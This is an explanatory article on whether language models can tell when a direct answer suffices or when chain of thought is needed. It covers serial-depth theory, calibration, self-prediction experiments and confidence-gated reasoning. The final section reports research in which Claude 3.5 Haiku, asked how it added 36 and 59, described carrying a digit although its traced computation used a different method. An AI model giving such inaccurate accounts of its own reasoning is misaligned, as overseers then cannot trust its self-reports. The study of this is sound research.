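# Whether language models know the limits of per-token computation and when they need chain of thought

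## What one forward pass can do, and what it means for a model to know its limits

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, and they put every piece through the same number of processing stages. A model asked for the capital of France and a model asked to multiply two seven-digit numbers both run through those stages once before the first piece of the answer appears. One pass through the stages is enough for some questions. On others, the model does much better if it first writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain of thought. A model that could tell which questions benefit from these steps could skip them on the rest, and its users would know when to distrust a quick reply. Researchers disagree about whether models can do this, partly because "knowing" a limit can mean several things, and partly because the limit itself is harder to locate than this simple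 description suggests.

### Tokens, layers and serial depth

A language model processes text as tokens, which Quanta Magazine (2025) describes as whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text use information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The model uses the top layer's output at the last position to pick the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. Essentially all large language models use this design, called the transformer.

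Engineers choose the number of layers when they design a model, and it stays the same for every token. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the 32-billion-parameter version has 64. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but layer 11 can't start until layer 10 has finished. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of a pass, which is how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the last. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain this limit in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey of the theory. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel but no more layers, and so do filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer.

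A deeper model can do more computation in one pass, but researchers at MIT's Poggio Lab point out that the added layers use the same amount of computation on every pass, whether the problem is easy or hard. Some experimental designs instead run through the same layers several times. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped models can perform the same deterministic computations as chain of thought in the same number of rounds. A standard transformer can continue computing only by writing another token.

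A written token carries little information. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so each one conveys at most 17 bits. But the first layer of the next pass receives the token as input, so it can use a result that took forty layers to compute. In a standard transformer, written tokens are the only way to pass results from later layers back to earlier ones.

### The theoretical bound

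Complexity theorists have made the cap precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1). The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input but the depth, the longest path from input to output, stays constant. These problems are highly parallel, since longer inputs need more gates but not more steps in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the consequences for language models in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC0, provided its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit of constant depth and stacks the circuits. Since the number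 of layers is constant, so is the total depth. The transformer is still limited to TC0 if its chain of thought grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. If the chain may grow polynomially, then under one common idealisation of attention the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, the class P. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on four arithmetic problems in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. On the three that were inherently serial, their transformers could represent the right function only with chain of thought.

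It is less clear how much this implies for a particular model and question. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. So the claim that a transformer cannot evaluate a long Boolean formula or follow objects through a series of shuffles in one forward pass rests on a widely held conjecture.

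The results also concern inputs that grow without limit. A 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu does not depend on the conjecture, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that the theorem would start to limit Qwen-2.5-7B only when the prompt length is a number with more than 10^34 digits.

There is also a gap between what a chain of thought could express and what a model can learn. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied chains that a model can learn to extend reliably past the lengths it saw in training. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking position, these chains also stay inside TC0. The theory explains why writing steps down can matter, but it doesn't identify the everyday questions for which it does.

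### A worked example

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 637 questions like this one: what is the last letter of the capital of Haryana, a state in northern India? The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is h. The model has to identify the city before it can look up the spelling. To answer directly, without writing the city's name, it has to reach Chandigarh partway through its layers and use the remaining layers to find the last letter. It has to recall that letter from memory because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. Answering directly, DeepSeek V3 got 61% of the questions right and Kimi K2 got 69%.

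With a chain of thought, the model first writes that the capital is Chandigarh. The name is then part of the input, so the next pass can use all the layers for the spelling. This matters more as the question gets longer. A longer question might require the letter three places further on in the alphabet (k), then the chemical element with that symbol (potassium), then its atomic number (19). To answer directly, the model would have to complete five dependent steps in one pass through its layers. With a written chain, it still has to get every step right, but each step starts from the bottom layer with the previous result in the input.

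Brauer and colleagues saw this difference inside DeepSeek V3. They gave the model small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before, and examined it with a logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into the tokens they most resemble. When the model answered directly, the values appeared in order at the answer position, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The comparison averages 500 examples per condition on a single task, and the researchers present it as a visual comparison.

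The number of steps in a problem doesn't settle whether a model can answer it directly. DeepSeek V3 got 31% of those equation problems right without working through them, but only 21% of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The sums should need less depth than the equations, because the model can look up both facts in parallel.

The model also doesn't use all its layers to work on the problem. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied direct answers to sums such as 42 + 20 - 15 in two small Llama models from Meta. On sums of three numbers, Llama-3-8B lost almost no accuracy when the researchers stopped tokens from exchanging information for nearly the first half of its layers, then let the last position read from the others in just two layers. The model did the arithmetic at the last position, in the upper layers.

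In their figures, Llama-3-8B was right 30% of the time on problems of the form A - B + C, and Llama-3.1-8B was right 98% of the time. The two models were trained differently, and their scores diverged even though they have the same number of layers and the problem has the same number of steps.

Training data can also let a model skip the intermediate steps. A model may be able to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born without looking up either the year or the host, because her name and "United States" appeared together often enough in training. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes questions whose opening name and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter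 control, in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models, which included GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts in a direct answer, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

A model could understand the transformer design perfectly, count its own layers and the steps in a question, and still be wrong about whether it could answer in one forward pass. That limit depends on what the model's own training put into its parameters.

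### Where written reasoning helps

An earlier, much-cited survey, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), examined which tasks benefit from chain of thought. Of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, 110 compared chain of thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without. The researchers did not count this last difference as a success because chain of thought uses more computation, and a fair test would give direct answering the same budget.

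Sprague and colleagues' own experiments, on 14 models and 20 datasets, gave similar results. The clearest evidence came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that chain of thought helped mainly with carrying it out, which involves keeping track of intermediate values and operating on them. This finding fits the serial-depth account, as does the small benefit on questions that have several steps, none of them hard. However, the experiments used 2024 models that were prompted to reason. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, and the division between mathematics and everything else may not hold in the same form for them.

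Kurtulush also tested small models of that earlier type, sorting problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, by a rough count of the equations involved. As the count rose from one to seven or more, the direct accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 45.5% to 15.4%. With chain of thought, it stayed between 82% and 89%. This pattern is closer to what the theory leads us to expect than an average over a whole benchmark could be, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from the benefit of more computation.

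Chain of thought can also lower a model's score. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, it cut the score of Qwen-2.5-7B from 74% to 46% but raised that of the 32-billion-parameter version from 62% to 85%. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. Without chain of thought, the models could still write up to 256 tokens of code, so the results are weak evidence about single passes. They do show that, on the same exercises, one model may do better with chain of thought and another from the same family may do better without it.

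### Statements, forecasts and choices

A model might get questions like the Haryana one right about two-thirds of the time when it answers immediately. If it knows this, it could show that knowledge in what it says about its limits, what it predicts, or what it chooses to do.

A model's statements about its own limits are the easiest evidence to collect. When asked in general terms, a model may write that it can recall single facts immediately but should work through multi-step problems before answering. Researchers can compare such a statement with the model's measured accuracy on each type of task. But training text contains many descriptions of language models, so a correct statement may show only that the model has learned those descriptions.

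To make a forecast, the model estimates the probability that it will answer a particular question correctly before it answers. This requires more than general remarks about problems with several steps, because the model has to distinguish the question about Haryana from an equally long one about Kerala that it will get wrong. It can make one forecast for a direct answer and another for an answer after reasoning.

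Researchers can test whether a model chooses to reason at the right times without asking it to express its limits in words or numbers. They let it either reason or answer immediately, and see whether it writes out steps on the questions where steps help. People often start working on paper at the right moment without being able to say why, and training that rewards good choices could produce the same habit in a model.

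A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It could forecast the accuracy of its direct answers well but still reason step by step on every question because its training favoured long answers. It could also choose well when to reason but describe that policy wrongly when asked. An experiment that tests a model's statements therefore doesn't show how well it chooses, and much of the disagreement about whether models "know" their limits comes from studies that tested different things.

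### Measuring whether a model knows

The quantity that a good choice depends on is the reasoning gain. For one model and one question, it is

reasoning gain = P(right with chain of thought) - P(right with a direct answer).

If a model gets a question right in 30 of 100 direct attempts and in 90 of 100 attempts with reasoning, the gain from reasoning is 0.6. A gain near zero can mean that the question is easy enough to answer directly or too hard even with reasoning. A negative gain means that reasoning lowers accuracy.

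Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's result in each mode is certain, and that 100 questions fall out like this:

| | Right with chain of thought | Wrong with chain of thought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right directly** | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| **Wrong directly** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Reasoning about everything gets 80 right, and never reasoning gets 60, so the average gain is 0.2. The ideal policy reasons on the 25 questions where only reasoning works and answers the rest at once. It gets 85 right, and no policy can do better, since 15 questions are beyond the model in both modes. Several other policies reach the same score less efficiently:

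| Policy | Questions reasoned about | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0 | 60 |
| Reason about 25 questions picked at random | 25 | 65 on average |
| Reason only where the gain is positive | 25 | 85 |
| Reason wherever the direct answer is wrong | 40 | 85 |
| Reason wherever reasoning leads to the right answer | 80 | 85 |
| Always reason | 100 | 80 |

A model that knew exactly when its direct answers failed would reason about 40 questions, but 15 of those chains would be wasted on problems it can't solve even with reasoning. Accuracy doesn't measure this waste, so a test of mode choice has to count chains as well as right answers. The ideal policy scores only 5 points higher than constant reasoning, and its main advantage is that it avoids 75 chains.

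Real data look similar but noisier. Kurtulush gave Qwen-2.5-7B 800 questions from MMLU and 800 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, the model got 80 questions right only with reasoning and 44 right only when answering directly. Choosing the better mode for each question would have scored about 84%, against 79% for always reasoning. On ARC the counts were 39 and 39, so reasoning gave no average gain, though the two modes differed on 78 questions. Those differences may not be something a model could learn to predict, because he ran each question only once per mode. When a model is close to guessing on a multiple-choice question, it will often get it right in one run and wrong in the other, and guessing would produce an even split. Only repeated attempts at each question can show whether there was a stable gain for the model to know about.

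Calibration and discrimination measure how good a model's forecasts of its own success are. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. When a well-calibrated model gives questions a 70% chance of success, it gets about 70% of them right. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank the questions the model gets right above the ones it gets wrong. It is commonly scored as the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

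A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and the reverse. Suppose it forecasts whether each of its direct answers to the 100 questions above will be right, and gives every one a 60% chance. Since 60 of the answers are right, the calibration is perfect, but the forecasts are useless for deciding which questions to reason about. Now suppose it gives 90% to each of the 60 it will get right and 80% to each of the 40 it will get wrong. The average forecast is 86%, which is far too high, but the ranking has no errors. A user who noticed the pattern could have the model reason about exactly the 40 questions it gave 80%. Users can often correct poor calibration in this way, but they can't recover a ranking that the forecasts don't contain.

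Even with that perfect ranking, the model would write 40 chains of thought when 25 would be enough. To identify those 25 questions, it would also need to predict its success with reasoning and compare that with its predicted success without reasoning on each question.

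## The view that models have a usable sense of what they can answer directly

On the most favourable reading of the evidence, a model has an internal signal of how well it can answer each question, and the signal is good enough to act on. Every forward pass ends with a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model puts 95% on the letter h when it answers the question about Haryana, but spreads its probability over six letters when it answers a similar question about Kerala. Something in its layers then already distinguishes the two questions, and the model could use the same information to predict whether it will answer correctly or to choose whether to use chain of thought.

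### Asking a model whether it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) shaped much of the later research. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them trained only to predict text. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

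Open questions have no list of options, so the researchers introduced two other measures. For the first, the model writes an answer and then reads a follow-up question about whether that answer is true. P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". When the prompt included several examples, P(True) was well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right more often than the model's answers in general. P(True) worked better when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. But the model judges an answer it has already written, so P(True) doesn't predict, before the model answers, whether it will be right.

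P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's prediction, from the question alone, of the share of its sampled answers that would be right. The researchers added a small output layer to the model and trained it to make this prediction. A model trained this way only on trivia could still distinguish the mathematics, coding and story-completion problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, although its probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a document with the relevant facts or a correct hint for a mathematics problem, and it changed sensibly in response to misleading hints, even though the training had included neither documents nor hints.

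A usable sense of competence should behave this way, but P(IK) gives only one number per question, so it can't show whether reasoning would raise the model's chances of answering correctly. Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that the model might just be learning how hard questions are in general. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

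### Predicting an answer by computing it

If a model knows something about its own success that an outsider couldn't work out from the question, some mechanism must supply that knowledge. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposed one called self-simulation. Suppose someone asks a model how it would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", but wants only the second letter of the continuation. The early layers could work out that the model would write "Fuji", and the later layers could then pick out the "u", without the model ever writing "Fuji". The two steps are the same as in the Haryana question, except that the first predicts the model's own behaviour instead of retrieving a fact about India.

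To test whether models have this kind of access, the researchers fine-tuned several of them on up to 30,000 questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. On types of prompt that the training had not covered, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% on itself. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about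 35%.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The new training data contained no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A memorised self-description would still have described the old behaviour, so this result favours the view that the model has some access to its current behaviour when it makes predictions.

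A model that partly computes its answer also computes how its probability is spread over the alternatives, and Binder and colleagues suggest that it could use that spread to state its confidence, for example "I'm 80% confident". Consistent with this, their models' predictions reflected less likely responses even though training had used only each model's most likely one. If a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this type, training cut Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas a model trained on another model's behaviour only reached 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties. Even a perfect reading of the spread would show only how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are right.

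Binder and colleagues present self-simulation as speculation, and they did not look inside the models for the two steps. Ackerman (2025) provides some independent behavioural support in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, where he tested models without fine-tuning them first. In his Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before and a message that its earlier answer was wrong, but not the answer itself. It then has to give a different answer. To do this reliably, it must work out what it would have said and avoid it.

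Models also change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman measured how often each model switched after a neutral message that its response had been lost. He scored the additional switching after the other message as a share of the maximum possible increase. For example, a model that switched on 20% of questions after the neutral message and 60% after the other message would score (60 - 20) / (100 - 20) = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5. He then checked whether simpler strategies, such as guessing, picking an implausible option or answering more randomly, could explain the switching. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini switched in a way that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of questions he used for the check. They tended to switch to the option that had come second the first time.

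In Ackerman's data, the models switched answers more often when they had been unsure. This fits the view less well, because a model should find it easiest to avoid an answer it was sure to give. A strong preference for one answer may be hard to override, even for a model that has identified it.

### Why long outputs should be harder

Self-simulation has to fit inside a single forward pass. The model needs enough layers to reach its answer and a few more to compute something about it. This works for a one-word continuation but shouldn't work for a story, because each word depends on the words before it and the model would need hundreds of passes to determine how the story goes.

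Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would name the main character of a story, and how long their response would be. On all three, the models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. Self-simulation gives a specific reason to expect these failures, but they don't prove that it explains the successes, since a long output is harder to predict by any method.

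A chain of thought is also a long output. If models forecast their success by simulating themselves, they should have useful information about their direct answers but much less about the result of several hundred tokens of reasoning. They would then have a good estimate of only one of the two probabilities that determine the reasoning gain. Even their forecasts of direct answers might fail when a question needs nearly all the layers, because few would be left to compute anything about the result. Binder and colleagues did not test this last point.

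Models also failed to show self-knowledge on some tasks where length wasn't the obstacle. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5%. Training models to predict their own behaviour also didn't consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

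### Acting on confidence

Ackerman's other test, the Delegate Game, uses a model's choices rather than its reported confidence, which may only echo its training text. He took the idea from animal studies in which an animal can decline a trial when it is unsure. The model is first shown how a teammate did on other questions. It is then given a difficult question, which it can answer or pass to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score. A model with a usable sense of its own competence should answer the questions it would get right and pass the rest to the teammate.

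Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether its decisions followed its earlier results. He used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together after removing the influence of other factors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those factors included the question's subject, length and proportion of symbols and, for science questions, how hard people had rated it. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also removed the influence of the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

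Across 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, and four sets of science and general-knowledge questions, many of the correlations between models' decisions and the correctness of their answers were above zero, but the highest was only 0.3. Newer models generally did better. Because models are sometimes sure and wrong, correctness is a rough measure of confidence, so Ackerman also compared the decisions with how widely each model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. The decisions followed this measure of uncertainty more closely, with a significant relationship in most of the models he could examine and a highest correlation close to 0.5.

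That is evidence for the view, and it holds even when the model doesn't write an answer first. In one variant of the game, models could still succeed when they produced only a single token, either to answer or to delegate, so they had to decide within one forward pass.

The signal had little practical value, however. Dividing the questions well would let a model and its teammate score higher together than either did alone, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 8.6 on SimpleQA (short factual questions). Ackerman suggests several reasons for the other models' failure. Some tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering in 15 of 16 comparisons. The signal may also change with the context, since models changed their earlier answers on nearly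 30% of the questions they kept. Models also relied on misleading features of the questions. Several delegated questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those.

### What a probe can read before reasoning starts

The Delegate Game concerns direct answers, but the gain from reasoning also depends on how well a model does with a chain of thought. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would succeed with a chain of thought before it had written any of it. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

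The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B reason in writing through problems from three mathematics collections: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and a set of olympiad problems. They marked each final answer right or wrong, then trained a separate probe on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer was right. For each model and collection, they used 10,000 problems for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them solved, so random guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text of the prompt.

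| Model and problems | Probe before the first token | BERT, from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Cn-k12 | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-7B, AQuA | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Cn-k12 | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |

The probe did better than BERT in all six cases. For Llama on olympiad and school problems, reading the activations after the chain finished hardly improved the prediction, so most of the information the probe could use was there at the start. This is surprising if simulating the chain is the only way to forecast its result, because these chains averaged between 255 and 402 tokens, too many for a single forward pass to simulate.

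A simpler explanation is that the probe mostly detects how hard the problem looks. BERT has no access to Llama's activations, yet it got most of the way to the probe's score on the school and olympiad problems. With 1,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gaps could be noise. The larger gaps could arise because Llama is better at mathematics than BERT, which would make its activations a better guide to difficulty. The researchers also stopped every chain at 512 tokens, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting problems that would run over the limit.

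The probe also predicts success with reasoning rather than the gain from it. Llama could directly solve about a third of the school problems that it solved with a chain of thought. A perfect probe would mark those problems as promising, even though the model would gain nothing by reasoning about them. On AQuA, the share was only about one in eight, so success and gain nearly coincide there, but the Llama probe also did worst on that dataset.

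Finally, a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the researchers had to train a classifier to extract it, and the model itself may not use it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating confidence in high-stakes fields and reported shortcomings in those that read internal representations.

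### Letting confidence decide when to reason

The most direct test of this view is to let a model's confidence in its direct answer decide whether it reasons. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, three open-weight models that can work with or without extended reasoning. Each model first answers directly, and its answer gets a confidence score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the direct answer stands. Otherwise, the model starts again with a chain of thought.

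The researchers compared four scores, none of which requires further training or repeated sampling:

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | exp(-(1/T) × the sum of log p(t)), where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t |
| Margin | p(most likely prediction) - p(second most likely prediction) |
| P(True) | the probability of "A" when the model sees its answer and must choose between (A) True and (B) False |
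| Stated confidence | a number from 0.0 to 1.0 that the model writes after its answer |

High perplexity means low confidence, so the comparison with the threshold is reversed for that score. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of about 1.67, and an answer the model is certain of has a perplexity of 1. If the model gives 55% to option A and 40% to option B, the margin is 0.15.

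The test covered 10,043 questions from seven datasets. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday reasoning, MMLU-redux is a corrected version of part of the MMLU exam, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and GPQA contains the graduate-level science questions that Ackerman also used. The other two are MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories, and a set of questions from the American law school admission test.

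As a lower baseline, the researchers calculated what would happen if the model reasoned about the same share of questions chosen at random. If that share is r, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1 - r) × accuracy of direct answers + r × accuracy with chain of thought.

As an upper baseline, they used an oracle that knows whether each direct answer is right and reasons whenever it is wrong.

A threshold is only useful if it can be set in advance, so the researchers chose it using 10% of the questions and applied it to the other 90%. They picked the threshold that used the fewest chains of thought while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of reasoning on every question. They repeated this with 100 random splits. For each model, the table shows the score that avoided the most chains, along with the accuracy the formula gives if the same number of chains were assigned to questions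 at random.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, never reasoning** | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| **Accuracy, always reasoning** | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| **Best score** | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| **Questions reasoned about** | 68.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| **Accuracy with that score** | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| **Accuracy, same share at random** | 71.7% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
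| **Accuracy, oracle** | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| **Questions the oracle reasoned about** | 45.9% | 32.2% | 42.2% |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that confidence removed 25 to 30% of the chains for the two larger models, while accuracy fell by one point or less. GPT-OSS-20B would have lost about eight points if it had skipped the same number of chains at random, so its margin score clearly carried information about which questions needed a chain. For Qwen3-8B, confidence removed only about 9% of the chains, and no score beat random choice across the full range of thresholds.

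GPT-OSS-20B skipped 32% of its chains of thought but saved only 13% of the tokens it would have saved by never reasoning, probably because the questions a model is confident about are also the ones on which its chains are short.

The saving also varied by subject. On MMLU-redux, StrategyQA and MuSR, the larger models could match the accuracy of constant reasoning with 30 to 50% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, direct answers were so often wrong that few chains of thought could be skipped. On GPQA, the oracle's savings showed that many direct answers were right, but the confidence scores identified them poorly. A score could therefore do well on a mixture of datasets partly by separating school mathematics from other questions. The savings within single datasets show that this doesn't fully explain the overall result, although skipping chains of thought is also less risky where reasoning adds little.

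The researchers repeated the test on a stream of questions, adjusting the threshold to the scores seen so far. The averages were similar, but margin and perplexity became less stable on the Qwen models.

### When stated confidence does worse than chance

The four scores don't agree, which suggests that they don't all measure the same internal signal. For GPT-OSS-20B, margin and perplexity beat random choice at every budget, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than random. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best score. Margin and perplexity helped there only when few questions could be answered with reasoning, because their values were too close together to set a good threshold.

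Stated confidence is the score closest to asking a model whether it needs to think, and it was almost useless for reducing how often models used chain of thought. All three models had to reason through roughly 99% or more of the questions to keep accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning.

A confidence score can rank direct answers fairly well and still do worse than random at choosing which questions to reason about, because the questions with low confidence may be too hard even with reasoning. In the 100-question example, reasoning about the 15 questions that the model gets wrong both ways gains nothing, while reasoning about 15 random questions gains three right answers on average. Lewis-Lim and colleagues connect the differences between models to discrimination, which was generally better in the two larger models, but a score that discriminated perfectly could still fail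 in this way.

The best defense of the view that models have a usable sense of their limits is that the information exists but models are bad at putting it into words. GPT-OSS-20B supports this, since its token probabilities were informative when its stated confidence wasn't. However, to use this signal, a person must have access to the token probabilities, know which score works for that model, and have questions with known answers to set the threshold. The model doesn't decide by itself whether to answer directly, and even the successful scores come after a direct attempt, so they aren't strictly forecasts.

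Training may improve a model's sense of what it can answer directly. *Think Just Enough* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model assesses its confidence at intermediate steps and stops once it has reasoned enough. Confidence was more reliable in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason than in standard language models.

### What the oracle leaves out

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also sorted the questions by what the gate did, using the best score for each model. The gate rarely skipped a chain that would have corrected a wrong answer, doing so on 1.2 to 1.3% of questions. Its usual mistake was to trigger reasoning when the direct answer was already right, on 26.5% of questions for GPT-OSS-20B and 50.8% for Qwen3-8B. For example, when asked where to put a glass after drinking from it, a model correctly chose the dishwasher, but with a P(True) of only 0.59. The gate therefore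 sent the question to reasoning, which gave the same answer.

Most of the room for improvement relative to the oracle lies in avoiding these unnecessary chains. But the oracle reasons whenever the direct answer is wrong, even if reasoning won't help, like the policy in the 100-question example that used 40 chains where 25 were enough. For GPT-OSS-20B, the oracle used reasoning on 45.9% of the questions and raised accuracy from 54.1% to 85.0%. Reasoning corrected the answers to 30.9% of all questions and left 15.0% wrong, so about a third of the oracle's chains failed to correct the answer. For the Qwen models, the share was 38%.

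A model that could accurately predict how much reasoning would help on each question could get the same 85.0% accuracy while using chain of thought on only 30.9% of the questions. But it would need to predict whether it would succeed with reasoning, and self-simulation can't predict the result of such a long output.

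## The view that models only repeat descriptions of thinking

A more sceptical view is that when a model explains how it reached an answer, it only reproduces the kinds of explanation found in text written by people. The training text includes teachers explaining addition, programmers describing computers and journalists describing chatbots. It can't describe what happens inside the layers of a model that didn't exist when people wrote it. Training to predict text therefore rewards the explanation a person would give. Later training on human ratings rewards explanations that look right to the raters, who can't see the layers either. In ordinary training, nobody checks an explanation against the computation and corrects the model when the two differ.

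If this view is right, models should describe their thinking the way people describe theirs, even where they compute differently. They should also report mental acts that people often report, such as having a word in mind, when no such act has occurred.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers when it answers directly. The researchers built a replacement model that imitates Haiku but has 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Many features respond to a recognisable idea, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then traced which features activated which others between the question and the answer.

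"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for computing 36 + 59. One works out the rough size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate an entry in what amounts to a memorised addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to answer 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a one from the units to the tens.

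The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and afterwards asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They had also traced the one-word answer in this conversation and found the same features active as before. So the model described the method that schools teach, although it had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to how the model was trained. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through adjustments to its parameters that nobody designed or described.

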